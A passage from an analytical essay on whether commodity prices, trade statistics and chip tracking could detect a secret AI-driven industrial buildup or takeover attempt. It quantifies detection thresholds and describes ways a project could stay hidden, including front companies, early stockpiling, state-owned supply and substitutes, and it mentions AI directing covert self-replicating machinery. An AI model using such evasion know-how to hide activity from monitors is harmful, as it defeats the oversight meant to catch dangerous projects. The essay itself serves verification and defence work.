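| Elasticity of 0.16 (staple crops) | 4 | 4% |
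| Elasticity of 0.5 (copper, first year) | 36 | 36% |
| Volatility of 3% | 3 | 3% |
| Volatility of 9% | 29 | 29% |

The time until a signal appears depends on the square of each input, so small errors matter. An analyst who assumes an elasticity of 0.3 when it is really 0.4 will expect a signal after 13 months, but it will take 23.

The two-sigma test is also lenient. When the expected effect is exactly twice the noise, ordinary movements are as likely to hide part of it as to add to it, so a real project passes the test only half the time. To catch five projects out of six, the analyst has to wait 29 months. Chance alone also produces a rise this large about 2% of the time, so an analyst watching 50 unrelated markets should expect about one false alarm, and more if they repeat the test every month.

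Markets have also become noisier. *Forecasting the Volatility of Energy Transition Metals* (2025) measures volatility by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the price divided by its average. For copper, this measure was 30% higher in 2016–22 than in 2012–15. If monthly volatility rose by the same proportion, the 13-month wait would become 22 months.

Known demand for copper is also growing. The same study cites an International Energy Agency projection in which the world reaches net-zero emissions and uses three times as much copper in 2050 as in 2022. Demand would grow by about 4% a year, or a third of a percent a month, which is more than three times the growth from a secret project that adds 0.1% a month. An analyst would have to know the growth in known demand very precisely before attributing the remainder to a secret project.

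*Quantifying Demand Shocks in the Green and Digital Transition* (2026) offers a way to remove some of the known growth. It uses Google searches to build monthly indexes of demand for cobalt, copper and nickel from energy and digital technology, then separates the price effects of that demand from those of supply and other demand for each metal. Technology demand has a gradual, lasting effect on prices, especially for copper and nickel, while the other shocks act faster and fade sooner.

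Few people would search the web for a project they had never heard of, so this method would probably count a secret buildup as part of the other demand. If the public indexes explained half of the monthly variation in price, the waiting time would halve, from 13 months to between six and seven. But the study's indexes only partly capture AI data centres, so some ordinary AI construction would fall into the same category as a secret AI project, and the analyst most needs to tell those two apart.

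### Steel, copper and gallium

The same tonnage is trivial in one market and enormous in another. The world makes roughly 1.9 billion tonnes of steel a year, 27 million tonnes of refined copper and 750 tonnes of gallium, a metal used in radar and power electronics. Since the project's share of the market after *T* months is *sT*, the price formula gives the share it must reach by then to be noticed:

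threshold share = 2*σε*√*T*.

The table below applies this to a buildup lasting one year. The copper elasticity is Boer and colleagues' estimate, and the others are assumptions. Steelmakers have a lot of idle capacity, so steel supply should respond strongly to price. Gallium is mostly a by-product of aluminium refining, so its supply should respond weakly.

| Market | Elasticity | Monthly volatility | Price threshold after a year | Residual threshold |
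|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1.0 | 6% | 42% (790 million tonnes a year) | 2% (38 million tonnes) |
| Copper | 0.5 | 6% | 21% (5.6 million tonnes) | 2% (540,000 tonnes) |
| Gallium | 0.2 | 10% | 14% (about 100 tonnes) | 10% (75 tonnes) |

The last column, for the residual method, assumes that unexplained gaps in the steel and copper accounts are normally no more than 2%, as in the EIA's crude oil accounts before they deteriorated. Metal accounts probably have larger gaps, because governments can hide stockpiles in them, as the American tungsten figures show. The 10% for gallium is a guess, because the market is tiny and has few public records.

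Even on these generous assumptions, a project could use 38 million tonnes of steel a year, roughly Germany's annual output, without standing out in the world balance. It could also use half a million tonnes of copper. AI computing on its own would need far less. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts. If each megawatt of data centre needed 50 tonnes of copper, a generous allowance, the site would need 6,500 tonnes, or about 0.02% of annual world output.

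Averaging over more years lets the residual method detect smaller hidden uses if the errors are random, because overestimates in some years cancel underestimates in others. A hidden use of 2% of the market would stand out after one year, one of 1% after four years and one of 0.5% after 16. But the main errors in the American oil accounts were systematic, so averaging would not have corrected them.

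Gallium looks like the best market to watch because extra demand of about 100 tonnes a year would move the price, but the price might not reveal a Chinese project. Almost all primary gallium comes from China, so the project could take what it needed before the metal reached the market. Foreign buyers would see only a fall in exports, which China could attribute to its existing public export controls.

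### Doubling times

The formula assumes that the project adds the same tonnage every month, but a buildup that uses its output to build more factories grows exponentially. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the fastest rate at which an economy could reproduce itself if AI and robots could do all the work that people do now. Binder based the calculation on the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others.

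The estimate was that an economy run by robot workers would double roughly every year, or in well under two years once construction delays are included. About four fifths of output now goes to consumption, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, since extra factories would have no workers to run them. Robot workers would remove that limit, and the economy would double every 20 months even if it reinvested only half its output.

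Binder expects the start to be slower, because the world has few robots and not enough machine tools to make many more. Overall production would take several years to double the first time, and electricity generation would take about four years. Other researchers think much faster growth is possible later. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case that production could double every week, and the natural resource limits that might prevent it.

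Going from 1% to 13% of a market takes 3.7 doublings. That is almost four years for a project that doubles yearly and under four months for one that doubles monthly. The growth rate also changes the threshold. The table below uses an elasticity of 0.3 and a volatility of 6%, and starts when the project uses 1% of the market. The last column shows how much longer the project would take to use as much as the whole market did at the start.

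| Doubling time | Price signal appears after | Share of the market by then | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 58 months | 28% | 22 months |
| Three months | 11 months | 13% | 9 months |
| One month | 2.8 months | 7% | 3.8 months |
| One week | 12 days | 3% | 5 weeks |

A faster-growing project can be detected at a smaller size, because the price has had less time to move for other reasons. But this gives observers only a small advantage. A project that doubles weekly is using about a ninth as much of the market when it is detected as one that doubles yearly, but observers then have five weeks to respond instead of almost two years.

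The fast cases are hard to reconcile with how markets work now. New mines can take 10 to 20 years to open, so a project that doubled every month would soon need more metal than anyone could sell it. It would then have to slow down or mine its own. The shortage would make the price signal larger, but it might not deter the project. Binder calculates that mining is only about 1% of an automated economy's output, so even large increases in its cost would hardly slow the economy as a whole.

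### Publication delays

Exchange prices are available immediately, while most other data come out weeks or months later. The table below gives the longest usual wait between a purchase and its publication, and how much a project would grow in that time. China published its August 2026 oil figures in the middle of September, so a purchase made on the first day of a month takes about six weeks to appear. Large listed companies in the United States have 40 days after a quarter ends to file their quarterly report. The US Geological Survey publishes its summary of each year's mineral production early the following year.

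| Source | Longest usual wait | Growth if doubling yearly | Growth if doubling monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange prices | none | none | none |
| Ships that broadcast their position | hours | almost none | almost none |
| Monthly customs and industry data | 1.5 months | 9% | 3-fold |
| Reliable estimates of hidden tanker cargoes | 2 months | 12% | 4-fold |
| Quarterly company accounts | 4.3 months | 28% | 20-fold |
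| Annual mineral statistics | 13 months | 112% | 8,000-fold |

For a slow project, late but accurate statistics can be more useful than an immediate price. On the earlier assumptions, a project that adds 0.1% of the market a month never gives a clear price signal. Its use averages 0.65% of the market in the first year, 1.85% in the second and 3.05% in the third. Only the third year's figure exceeds the 2% error in the best balances, and the statistics for that year come out in month 37, when the project uses 3.7% of the market. A project that adds 1% a month averages 6.5% in its first year, and would show up in both the annual statistics and the price in month 13.

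The two methods have different weaknesses, so they are more trustworthy when they agree. A balance relies on reported uses, and a builder can record steel for a secret plant as steel for bridges, but the false record does not change the price. However, a project that doubles every month would be finished or impossible to hide long before the annual figures appeared.

### How a project could stay below the threshold

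Splitting the purchases among several front companies would hide who was buying and could keep each order too small to attract attention, but the total would be the same, and so would the price effect. Several independent secret projects would be easier to detect than one. Three that each add 0.5% of the market a month would produce a price signal in about six months, while one alone would take 52 months. Observers would then know that someone was buying, but they might look for a single large buyer that did not exist.

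Buying early is a more effective disguise. Suppose a project will need 13% of a year's world output of some metal. If it buys the metal over ten years, it needs only 1.3% of world output each year, which raises the price by about 4%, less than an ordinary month's movement. China's oil purchases in 2025 had a similar effect on the price of crude. But the builder has to know its needs ten years ahead and store the metal. An AI that designed new machines shortly before building them could not have identified the metals to buy that far ahead.

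A state that owns mines can supply the project directly. If it diverts metal it used to export, the price rises just as if it had bought the same tonnage. If it opens new mines, the price is unaffected, although the mines are large and take years to develop. A state can also supply its own energy. Scher and Thiergart note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a state could power a large data centre without connecting it to the public grid.

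Substitutes weaken the signal in two ways. The project can spread its demand over several markets, for example by using aluminium cable when copper would attract attention. Ordinary buyers can switch too, which raises the elasticity of demand and lets the project take more metal for the same price rise. If substitution raised the combined elasticity from 0.3 to 0.6, the 13-month wait would become 52 months.

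The threshold matters least for a project that doesn't need to hide its purchases. A company that earned its money by selling AI services could openly buy power stations and robots, and those purchases would explain the rise in prices. Binder expects an open investment boom like this to come first, with investors bidding up machinery prices and construction wages, and the prices of physical goods rising for a time. If the company hid only the purpose of some of its factories, the size of the boom would not reveal that purpose. A separate secret project could also go unnoticed among the legitimate orders.

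Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a country that led in AI might openly become dominant through trade and investment, without breaking any international norm. The article argues that if the other countries traded with one another, the leader would need more than half of world output to outgrow them, and the United States has about a quarter. But Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar increase would take the American share to about 70%. The main reason for doubt in the article is that other countries would copy the new technology. To stop them, the leader would have to block many of its own companies' most profitable exports, which would be a much clearer warning than copper prices.

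A warning is useful only if others are willing to act on it. In a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that even a small nation with a large enough head start in AI could outgrow everyone else, unless others physically attacked it or imposed a very strong trade embargo.

### Watchers who know what to look for

Alchian needed only four share prices because he already had a short list of metals. A modern analyst with a similar list could ignore steel and watch markets in which a secret project would be a large customer. For AI, these include advanced chips and the machines that make them. Even there, public records leave a large gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million,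 it attributed 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million, about 17% of the total, belong to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into controlling the chips in declared sites, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They conclude that as the computing needed for a dangerous project falls, finding hidden chips is the first of these tasks to become impractical. Satellites reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100-class chips, but may miss smaller ones. Smaller sites also employ fewer people who might reveal their existence.

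Governments could do much better if they cooperated. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, has published a plan in which the United States and China jointly track their chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the group's estimate that inspectors would find 98.5% of existing chips, since they could use customer records and large data centres are conspicuous. Based on Koopmanschap and Barten's total, the missing 1.5% would be about 300,000 chips. The group calculates that a country secretly using that share would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The plan does not rely on trust, and these figures assume that China hides as many chips as it can, but the scenario also assumes that the American government makes only good decisions. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group adds that team members had different intuitions about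 covert projects and that substantial uncertainty remains.

The plan also confines fast, AI-driven industrial growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. This would make the economic signals much easier to interpret. At present an analyst has to show that a purchase of machine tools has no innocent explanation, but under the plan a large robot factory outside the zones would be a violation whatever its stated purpose.

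These signals would not help much if a project could gain power without building many factories. Davidson and MacAskill expect an industrial explosion to begin with AI directing human workers, who could make weapons or robots in existing plants and would need fewer new machines. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems in a data centre might skip robot factories altogether by directing laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological, self-replicating machines. The materials for the early work might fit in an ordinary laboratory's budget. Lee accepts that sufficiently capable AI would probably find some such method, but thinks it could take decades to develop.
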